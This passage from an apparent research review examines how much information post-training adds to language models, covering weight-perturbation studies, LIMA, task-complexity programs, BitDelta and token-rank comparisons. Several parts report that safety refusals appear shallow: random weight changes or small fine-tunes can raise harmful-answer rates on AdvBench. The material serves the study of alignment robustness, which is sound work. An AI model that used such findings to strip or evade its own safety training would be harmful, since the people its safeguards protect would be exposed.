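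The true number of bits is probably lower, because the method usually underestimates the volume and a larger volume means fewer bits. It very rarely overestimates the volume by much (the chance of a thousandfold overestimate is at most one in a thousand). Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimate is to the true value. The estimate seems to be well above the information the model contains, because it comes to about 39 bits per weight, while an ordinary file stores the whole model at 16 bits per weight, or about 500 million bits in total.

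The limit on KL divergence also affects the result. For Pythia, the volume grew roughly as the limit to the power D/2. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 nats should therefore multiply the volume by about 10^(15 million). This lowers the exponent of 360 million by only about 4%.

Local volume shrinks during training. In Pythia it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly, as expected if a network that has learned more takes more bits to describe. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a small image classifier to do badly on held-out pictures while fitting its training data. By the end of training it had a smaller local volume than a normally trained classifier, so local volume seems to depend on what a network has learned, even if its absolute values are uncertain.

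### Random changes that raise a score

A model's local volume depends on how many nearby networks behave like it. For adaptation, the more useful question is how many behave better. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define solution density as

δ(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m,

where θ is the model's weights, s is its score on a task, m is the required improvement, and ε adds an independent random number to every weight. In their density measurements, these numbers have a standard deviation σ of 0.005. If a typical weight is about 0.02, that makes the change about 25% as long as the original weights, more than ten times the relative update size of 1.5% that separates Qwen2.5 7B from its assistant version (Section 3).

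Gan and Isola made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. In a count of 500 copies per model, the share that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The share also rose with model size when they counted only copies that beat the original by some margin, such as five percentage points.

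The result for the smallest model fits Altaf's experiment in Section 3, where random noise of half the relative length ruined a model with 0.6 billion weights. Larger models evidently tolerate much more noise. But the density figures come from instruction-tuned models, so they apply to the region around weights that have already been through post-training. Gan and Isola also improved the base version of Olmo 3 7B by random search, which suggests that the effect does not require instruction tuning.

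Gan and Isola conclude that the altered models are specialists, and that those that gain most on one task tend to lose on others. They ranked 500 of the models on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from one. The result is near zero if the same models do well at every task, and near one if performance on one task does not predict performance on another. This value rose with model size.

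That conclusion needs some caution because measurement error has the same effect. If the altered models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated, which would also give a value near one.

Gan and Isola built a training method called RandOpt on these findings. It makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50. To answer a new question, it runs all 50 and takes the most common answer. In models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO with the same training computation. The largest gain was on Countdown, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 10.8% to 63.6%.

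The comparison favours RandOpt because PPO and GRPO answered each question only once. When Gan and Isola let the PPO and GRPO models vote too, accuracy rose consistently, and on Countdown the gap between the methods shrank as training went on. RandOpt was also much less effective when it kept only the single best altered model. However, the vote does not have to be repeated for every new question. Training Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on answers from its 50 altered versions raised its GSM8K score from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% the group achieved by voting.

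Part of RandOpt's gain comes from putting answers in the right format. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on GSM8K, Gan and Isola attribute 19.0 points to questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points to questions it had got wrong. That would put the original model's score at about 56%. Another table in the paper lists its score as 79.8%, probably because the marking was more lenient, and RandOpt's as 87.1%, a gain of only 7.3 points.

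Random search appears to need pre-training to work. Around untrained weights, it scored close to zero at every model size. In a smaller version of the experiment, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves of several shapes. Random changes to its weights produced varied, plausible continuations, and some fitted a new straight line better than the original network did. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes could not help. In an untrained network, the same changes had almost no effect on the output.

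### Rare in the whole space, common nearby

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that trained networks make up an extremely small share of everything the initialisation distribution can produce. Gan and Isola estimate the share of models around one trained model that are as good or better, which may be more than half when the model is large. These results are compatible because they are shares of different sets. Even if 60% of the models in the small ball of Section 1's worked example were improvements, they would fill practically none of the larger ball.

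Another difference is that an altered model counts towards local volume only if its predictions stay almost identical to the original's, whereas it can count towards solution density even if its predictions are very different, as long as its score doesn't fall.

Solution density also describes only one distance from the original model. With billions of weights, the random numbers average out, so every change has nearly the same length, about σ√D, and the draws land in a thin shell around the model. A density of 64% in that shell does not show how common improvements are closer in, where most post-training updates end, or further out.

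Both results can be expressed in bits. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) defines the information content of a solution as the negative logarithm of the share of weight space that solves the task. In the paper's practical interpretation, someone draws networks from a random number generator until one works, then records the generator's starting seed and the number of draws. If one network in a thousand works, it takes about a thousand draws, and writing down that number takes about ten bits.

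By the same reasoning, describing Pythia 31M from scratch takes up to 1.2 billion bits, but when 64% of random changes are good enough, describing one of them takes less than one bit beyond the base model and the seed. This is the most favourable case for the low-measure claim, but its significance depends on whether the altered models are really better.

### Similar gains without changing the weights

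Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They then kept the selection and the vote and changed only what they perturbed, to find out which parts of the method produce the gains.

They first perturbed only part of the network. On Countdown, Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 66.6% unaltered and 90.8% when RandOpt perturbed all the weights. Perturbing any single block recovered much of that gain, and perturbing one component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it.

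Next, they left every weight alone. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each member of the group of voters, Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit at every step and for every question. The member then always picked the token with the highest total. In probabilities, member i follows

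p_i(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(σ ε_v),

where p(v) is the original probability of token v and ε_v is its random number. With σ = 2, the value they used for Olmo, a token with a random number of 1 becomes about 7.4 times as probable relative to one with a random number of 0. Each member thus has a fixed and arbitrary taste in words, but the network behind it is the same.

The table compares results for Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The last column uses the most common of 50 answers from the original model, generated with ordinary random sampling and no selection of members.

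| Task | Original model | Perturbed weights | Perturbed outputs | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 63.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (harder maths) | 38.0% | 46.2% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Countdown | 66.6% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.4% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

Perturbing the outputs and perturbing the weights seem to work about equally well. Perturbing the outputs scored clearly higher on MATH-500 in runs that tried only 1,000 perturbations of each kind, but with 5,000 perturbations of the weights, the score for weights rose to 80.7%, close to the 81.3% for outputs. Dufour and colleagues also ran both methods with 5,000 perturbations, using Gan and Isola's code, on four models and seven tasks. The difference was not statistically significant in 22 of the 28 combinations.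 Perturbing the outputs was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three.

Voting explains why such a crude change helps. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. One attempt is usually wrong, but the most common answer across 50 attempts is almost always right. Random changes to the weights or the outputs produce varied answers to vote on, and so does ordinary sampling.

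Selection helps when the model is weak. On Countdown, ordinary voting with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct reached at most 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for perturbed weights and 37.5% for perturbed outputs. Selection can work for both kinds of perturbation because each member keeps the same perturbation across questions, so its score on the 200 training examples may predict how it does later. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers each time, so it has no fixed members to select.

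Selection can also favor a model that merely repeats one common answer. One of the tasks asks for the type of a chemical reaction, and always giving the most common type scores 31.9%. With Gan and Isola's code, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct scored 6.3% unaltered and exactly 31.9% with either kind of perturbation. The gain of more than 25 points therefore only brought the model to a score that requires no knowledge of chemistry.

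### How many of the improvements are real?

The output experiment shows that RandOpt's gains do not require specialised models near the original weights. It does not directly test solution density, which counts altered models individually, without a vote. But Dufour and colleagues also examined individual models from the Countdown search. The best one beat the original by 11 points on the questions used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new questions.

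Luck alone could produce a gap of that kind. Suppose a random change doesn't affect a model's ability but flips 40 of its answers on a 200-question test, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The model's score would then typically vary by about three points in either direction. Among 2,000 such models, the luckiest would appear about 11 points better than the original.

On 200 new questions, the selected models averaged 69.7%, models with unselected random changes averaged 69.4%, and the original scored 67.7%. Selection therefore added almost nothing to the gain from random changes. The selected changes also shared no detectable direction, and averaging the weights of the selected models gave scores close to the original's on most tasks.

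Chance also affects the density figures. If random changes reshuffled a model's errors without changing its ability, about half of the altered models would match or beat the original's score. Densities of 60% and 64% are not far above that. They are still remarkable evidence that the model tolerates random changes, since changes of this size might be expected to do serious damage, but they are much weaker evidence that most of the altered models can do something the original could not.

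Gröger and colleagues ran a stricter test. They made 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions, and re-tested them on another. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still beat the original for 12 of the 18 models. On average, only a fifth of the 20 did. Real improvements exist close to many models, but they are much less common in this test than the highest density figures suggest. Most of these models are smaller than the 32-billion-weight model used for those figures, so size may explain part of the difference.

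They repeated the search for nine behaviours (the styles, transformations and arbitrary rules of Section 4) and found improved models in only 8 of the 18 cases. They could also predict where improved models were likely, because they had already trained a shift adapter for each behaviour and measured how far its constant push could vary. Typically, the push kept at least 90% of its effect when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained strength, or when rotated by up to 34 degrees. The random search found no improved models where this range was narrowest, but where it was widest, 17% of the combinations of model and behaviour yielded one. This supports a modest version of Gan and Isola's idea, in which a random change sometimes produces the push that a task needs.

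Dufour and colleagues offer a related explanation for RandOpt, which is that a small enough change to the weights mainly shifts the logits, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. This approximation predicted 89.7% of the cases where a perturbation changed Olmo's next token at σ = 0.001, the noise level in most of their experiments, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation is poor, and found the highest densities at 32 billion weights. Dufour and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion weights and do not rule out useful structure around larger ones.

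The density measurements still hold, as does the finding that larger models tolerate more random change. The claim that these models are surrounded by experts is doubtful, at least at the sizes that anyone has checked on new questions. That doubt does not weaken the low-measure claim as a whole. Adding a random number to each logit is a very small intervention, and if it works as well as altering billions of weights, the model must already have been able to produce most of the answers.

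### Basins of stable behaviour

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much random change to their weights Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model can tolerate. The researchers moved each model's weights further and further in a random direction. They tested general knowledge, school maths, programming, and safe responses to the harmful requests in a set called AdvBench. Scores stayed almost level up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The researchers call the level region a basin, because a plot of the error rate has a flat floor and steep walls.

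Each ability has its own basin. Chen and colleagues attribute the broad basin for basic knowledge and language to pre-training, and argue that later training creates nearby basins for safety, maths and programming. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the basic one, while the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the basic one, so a random change could make the model unsafe while leaving its general knowledge intact.

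A modest sample of random directions is enough to support a claim about most directions, even in a space with billions of dimensions. If 44 random directions in a row leave the score unchanged, we can be 99% confident that more than 90% of all directions would. Chen and colleagues used this type of test on Qwen2.5 7B and established the same 90% bound for its AdvBench score at σ = 0.01, twice the noise level in the density measurements. The remaining directions can include very harmful ones, and training can find them (Section 9).

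One study finds that scores barely change among nearby models while another finds many improved models, partly because they use different tests. A model that already responds safely to nearly every AdvBench request has almost no room to improve, whereas its maths score can go up or down. Models with nearly the same score can also behave differently. In Chen and colleagues' maps, models inside a basin often worded their solutions differently and still reached the correct answer.

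The same fact explains how basins can widen during pre-training while Pythia's local volume shrinks. Local volume depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which grow more sensitive to the weights as a model learns more. A benchmark score changes only when an answer changes from right to wrong or back. Pre-training can therefore make a model's exact predictions easier to alter while making its benchmark performance harder to destroy.

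None of these studies measures the volume of aligned models. Pythia 31M is a base model, the random searches count models that score higher on particular tasks, and the safety basins surround models that already refuse harmful requests. A direct measurement would make random changes to a base model and count how many of the resulting models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A high density of improved models on single tasks is a poor guide to the result, because an aligned model has to meet many requirements at once. If a random change had a 60% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements, only about one change in 27,000 would meet them all.

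## How much information does post-training add?

Researchers can estimate how many bits of information ordinary post-training adds by looking for the shortest set of instructions that makes a base model perform as well as a trained one. This research grew out of a cruder measure, the number of examples that fine-tuning needs. Most of the research covers task adaptation, but the original experiment and a later test of models' output layers also cover alignment training, including responses to harmful requests.

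### A thousand examples

In 2023, when some developers were fine-tuning on millions of examples, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000. These contained about 750,000 tokens in total, and the researchers used no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They called the resulting model LIMA.

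Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58% and, in 65%, that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Further experiments varied the training data for a 7-billion-weight model, and ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Diverse questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions. But using up to sixteen times as many examples made no clear difference.

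LIMA's training set originally contained only single questions and answers. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of replies that the researchers graded as excellent from 45.2% to 76.1% in ten test conversations, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so the base model probably had most of the ability already.

Safety was a weaker point. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

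### What the votes measured

The crowd workers had to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and choose the answer that best satisfied the question. Their instructions didn't include checking facts. None of the six levels on ChatGPT's grading scale mentions correctness, and only answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get the top grade. A model could stop improving on that scale while still becoming more accurate. The human comparison also left out the untuned LLaMA, so it can't measure what fine-tuning added to the base model's knowledge.

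Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that votes can strongly favour a model that is less often correct. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. When asked LIMA's voting question, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the maths copy's on 0.24%, so it chose a wrong answer on at least 69.7% of them.

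People might have checked the arithmetic more carefully than GPT-4o did. Votes are also not always this misleading. On questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained for that task by 57% to 20%, and that copy was also more accurate, by 36% to 21%. But the style of an answer can evidently sway a vote enough to hide a threefold difference in accuracy.

### Scores that keep rising

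Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a small number of examples is enough when the score counts correct answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples, or as many as each dataset held, and adjusted all the weights. The tasks were school maths, two-step questions that combine facts, programming, and following precise instructions. The scores fitted a power law,

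P = a × D^(1/b),

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve. This table gives b for the smaller models, followed by the proportional increase in score that the formula predicts from ten times as many examples.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 7.66 (+35%) | 4.97 (+59%) | 5.47 (+52%) |
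| Two-step questions | 7.77 (+34%) | 7.75 (+35%) | 9.39 (+28%) |
| Programming | 23.43 (+10%) | 17.47 (+14%) | 7.11 (+38%) |
| Instructions (targeted data) | 11.90 (+21%) | 9.28 (+28%) | 10.00 (+26%) |
| Instructions (general data) | 21.12 (+12%) | 15.15 (+16%) | 14.54 (+17%) |

For Llama 3 8B on maths, where a is 19.47, the formula gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. It passes 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must fail before then. A handful of dataset sizes is also too few to distinguish a power law from other slowly rising curves. But the argument depends only on scores still rising when the data ran out, which they clearly were for maths. A similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, makes it unlikely that memorised test questions explain the rise.

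The 70-billion-weight Llama models scored higher throughout, but their scores on maths and two-step questions grew by a smaller proportion. On maths, Llama 3 70B's score grew by 29% per tenfold increase, against 37% for the 8B model. This fits the idea that fine-tuning adds less to a better base model, although the larger model gained slightly more in percentage points.

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers. Format errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. These counts are better evidence than the correlations the paper also reports. The total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 on maths), but each correlation rests on about four versions of a model,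 so the difference means little.

A model may make fewer reasoning errors because it has learned to reason better or because it more reliably uses an ability it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both readings. Their result refutes the idea that a few examples bring a model to its best score, but it doesn't show whether the ability came from pre-training or post-training.

### Facts from after the cutoff

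They also tested the origin claim directly, with 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends. Each event had a direct question (who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?) and a two-step question (who is that artist's father?). They compared the base model with a copy they had fine-tuned to answer two-step questions about older facts. They then supplied the new facts either by fine-tuning on the direct questions with their answers or by putting the event in the prompt.

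| Correct answers out of 100 | Base: direct | Base: two-step | Tuned copy: direct | Tuned copy: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Fact in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The fine-tuning data included the direct questions, so only the two-step questions test whether the model can use what it learned. Fine-tuning raised the base model's score on them by 25 points, which is good evidence that a model can learn a usable fact after pre-training.

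Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that earlier training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. When the models were fine-tuned on the facts, the copy already trained in reasoning gained 28 points on the two-step questions and the base model gained 25. With 100 questions, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The reasoning-trained copy gained twice as much as the base model when the fact was in the prompt (44 points against 22), but putting a fact in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

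The form of the training text also mattered. After training on plain statements of the events instead of questions and answers, the base model scored only 35 on the direct questions and 16 on the two-step ones.

The experiment contradicts the strict claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. But the amount of knowledge was tiny, since a hundred events at about 150 characters each make 15 kilobytes of text. To say whether post-training usually adds much, we need to count information rather than examples.

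### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this with task complexity. Section 1 gave their definition of C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to a model with weights θ. They define C(T_δ) in the same way for programs that have no model and must contain everything they need. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

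I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks. A program that solves school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English and plan a solution. A program that can use a good model might need only a few lines.

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to show that every shorter program fails, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. A working program therefore gives only an upper bound. The hypothesis requires C(T_δ) to be large, which only a lower bound could show, and even a useful upper bound is hard to find. So Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the second half of the hypothesis, and the first half, that C(T_δ) is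 large, remains a plausible assumption.

Their main contribution is to express the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis (Section 1) in one unit, by turning each into a program:

- A data program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions.
- An adapter program contains the trained values of a small add-on such as LoRA, usually at 16 bits each.
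- A prompt program contains text that it places in front of every question.

The programs use the model to compress the examples and prompts they store. This method, called arithmetic coding, stores a token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space. If LLaMA 65B needed three bits per token, LIMA's whole training set would fit into about 280 kilobytes, while the model takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

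The length measures only the finished program, not the data or computation used to find it. Training the maths adapters took a dataset of 395,000 examples, which doesn't count towards the length of an adapter program. A short program can therefore take a great deal of computation to find.

### How many bits did the tasks need?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model from Hugging Face. For most experiments they took each model at the end of its first training stage. This excludes midtraining, which may include practice on tasks like the ones tested. At that point the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. This table gives some of the programs they found. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

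| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | School maths | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | School maths | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | School maths | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | School maths | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
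| Olmo 3 7B | Following instructions | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |

The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, and the script that runs a prompt takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the program in the first row was also a prompt, only about 650 bits were left for its text. That is far too little to explain how to solve maths problems, so the text could do little more than show the model what kind of answer to write. Some of the improvement must come from the form of the answers, as in several experiments in Section 4, but a model that reaches 72.2% with so little help must have learned most of the necessary maths in pre-training.

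SmolLM3 seems to be an exception, because it reached its best score only with a program of about six gigabytes. That is roughly the size of a 16-bit copy of all its weights, so the program apparently replaces the whole model with a fine-tuned one. But six gigabytes is a very loose upper bound. The compressed maths dataset takes up only about 30 million bits, so a program that repeats the training run exactly, as in Section 1, could rebuild the same weights and be less than a thousandth of the size. The full-dataset programs that the researchers tried evidently didn't match that score, perhaps because they used different learning rates. The six-gigabyte figure therefore depends on which programs they tried, and is weak evidence of how much information SmolLM3 needed.

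Post-training changed these curves substantially. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the scores of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and post-training lets short programs reach them.

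There are two reasons to be cautious about how much of this effect to credit to post-training. First, the developers of both models included training data for these tasks in post-training, and a model trained on GSM8K problems needs few further instructions to solve them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point this out and, as a check, also plot results for translation and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but their text gives no before-and-after figures for these two tasks. Second, they count only the first training stage as pre-training, so their comparison also includes the effect of midtraining. For SmolLM3, the later stages before post-training covered 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 8 trillion in the first.

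### Can scores rise while the information stays small?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues by pointing to the target score δ in their definition. Reaching a slightly higher score on a task can take much more information. Olmo 3 32B reaches 72.2% with about half a kilobyte and 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, so the last six points take almost 300 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%. None of the larger programs they tried did substantially better, and they suggest that saturating the task may take considerably more information.

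The reply is consistent with the facts. A model's reasoning can keep improving as fine-tuning examples are added, even if a short program can describe the whole change to the model. The 7,500 maths examples in the earlier experiments are only a few megabytes of text, so they add very little information compared with the terabytes of text used in pre-training.

But the reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Since Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on program length and no minimum score, almost any curve is compatible with the hypothesis. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the adaptation is superficial, because one thinks 72% is a good score and the other wants 95%. The paper offers a good way to measure superficiality more than a test of whether alignment is superficial.

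This matters for safety, where the target may be far above 99%. Task complexity never falls as the target score rises, and it may rise greatly. The figures for maths at 72% or 78% don't show how long a program would need to be to reach such a target, and none of the tasks Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured involves refusals. They do suggest applying their measure to dangerous abilities, to find out how much easier a harmful task becomes when a model's weights are released.

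### One bit per weight

Another way to estimate the information in post-training is to compress the update itself. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept only the sign of each change that fine-tuning made to the weights. They replaced the sizes of the changes with a single number α for each weight matrix:

Δ̂ = α × sign(Δ),

where Δ is the matrix of changes and α starts as their average size. If three weights change by +0.002, −0.001 and +0.003, the compressed update changes them by +0.002, −0.002 and +0.002. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the values of α so that the compressed model's outputs matched the fine-tuned model's as closely as possible on 800 short pieces of web text.

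The method worked well on 17 fine-tuned models, including some trained with RLHF. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 22.7% on GSM8K before compression and 20.2% after, compared with 13.6% for its base model. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by another language model, fell only from 6.56 to 6.47 out of 10. The compressed update takes up 1.24 gigabytes, compared with 13.48 for the full model, and that includes the input and output layers, which the method leaves uncompressed. A low-rank approximation of the same size did worse, scoring 11.8% on GSM8K after a similar adjustment. This agrees with the long tail of weak directions that Altaf found in fine-tuning updates.

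The exact size of each change apparently matters little, but the average size matters. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that performance drops steeply when α departs from that average, and that keeping more than one bit per change improves the result.

One bit per weight sounds like very little, but for a model with seven billion weights it adds up to almost a gigabyte. For a small fine-tuning run, this greatly overstates the information added. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare the 3 billion weights of SmolLM3 with their compressed maths dataset, which takes up about 30 million bits. The signs alone would need a hundred times as much space as the data that produced them. (Their paper says that BitDelta's results "understate" the information in fine-tuning, but these figures show the opposite.)

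With heavy post-training, the data can take more bits to describe than the weight changes. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens. Even if they compressed to one bit each, they would fill 5.6 gigabytes, several times the space needed to store one bit per weight for the 7-billion-parameter version. If BitDelta worked as well on that model, storing the signs of the weight changes would give a shorter description than storing the data. Both methods give upper bounds on the information added, and which is tighter depends on how much data the developer used.

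### What a new output layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where in the model a change happens. They froze all of the base model except its last layer, which computes the logits from the final hidden state, and trained that layer to imitate the aligned version's next-token probabilities. The trained layer can change which words the model chooses, but not how earlier layers process the text. They count whatever it recovers of the aligned model's behavior as superficial and the rest as deep.

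The next table compares the base model, the developer's aligned version, the base model with a new output layer, and the base model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples. "Harmful answers" means the share of responses to AdvBench requests to which a GPT model gave the worst possible grade.

| Model | Test | Base | Aligned | New output layer | LIMA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
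| Llama 2 13B | Harmful answers | 80% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 92% | 6% | 12% | 68% |
| Qwen 3B | Harmful answers | 29% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | School maths | 3.7% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | School maths | 6.6% | 32.4% | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B | School maths | 22.4% | 44.0% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3B | School maths | 63.8% | 72.3% | 67.0% | 49.1% |

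By this test, nearly all of the measured safety training is superficial, but only a quarter to three fifths of the improvement in maths is. In one example of what was missing, Llama 2 with a new output layer was asked for the total cost of some pastries. It set out the steps like the aligned model and worked out the three amounts correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

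The safety result is less general than it looks. Chen and colleagues trained the new layer on 421 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others from the same set, which may be worded much like the training requests. The model still answers maths problems, so the layer doesn't make it refuse everything. But the test contains no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it can't show whether the model is using good judgement or refusing whenever certain words appear.

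The last column suggests that a thousand examples are not enough for alignment in the safety sense. Training on LIMA's dataset made both Llama 2 models give harmful answers more often, and after the same training Mistral gave them to two thirds of the requests. Only 13 of the examples involve a toxic or malevolent request, so it is not surprising that a model that learned to be helpful from the other 987 will also help someone with bad intentions.

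Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict "superficial" to what an output layer can recover. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on maths, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the best they had found. The output layer of Llama 2 7B contains about 131 million numbers, or 260 megabytes at 16 bits each, so a change confined to one layer can still take a lot of space to describe.

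The objection is sound, but Chen and colleagues' results still show that better maths can require a change deep inside the network's computation and yet take only a few hundred bits to bring about. A count of bits would miss the depth of that change. A short prompt can change how the earlier layers do the arithmetic because every layer processes it, whereas a new output layer can't, however many numbers it has.

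## How much do the model's outputs change?

Distance, rank and compressed size measure how post-training changes a model's weights, but users see only its text. Researchers can compare the text by giving the base model and the trained model the same words and checking what each would write next. Most of the trained models in these comparisons are general assistants that also learned to refuse harmful requests, so the results are more direct evidence about alignment than the maths experiments. The exception is a group of reasoning models trained on maths.

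### Would the base model have picked the same word?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had aligned models answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most probable token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and everything the aligned model had written so far, then checked where the base model ranked the aligned model's next token. The table shows the results for two official assistants and for Vicuna, a third-party assistant built on Llama 2.

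| Base model → aligned model | Ranked first | Second or third | Lower ("shifted") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B → Vicuna | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B → Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

When the chat model wrote a word that carries a fact, that word was usually the base model's first choice too. For example, Llama 2 Chat wrote "Chihuahua" when answering a question about the smallest breed of dog, and the base model would have chosen the same word at that point in the sentence. This supports the claim that facts come from pre-training.

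The shifted tokens include greetings and thanks, linking words such as "However", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The end-of-text marker comes first in all three lists of frequently shifted tokens, which makes sense because base models tend to carry on where an assistant would stop. The differences are largest early in the answer. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice ranks on average in the base model's top five, and near the end the base model gives it a probability close to 1.

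Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and they count safety disclaimers as part of that style. This classification is questionable for refusals, because the word "cannot" in the first sentence may determine whether someone gets help with a dangerous request, yet an average over tokens gives it the same weight as a comma.

### What agreement leaves out

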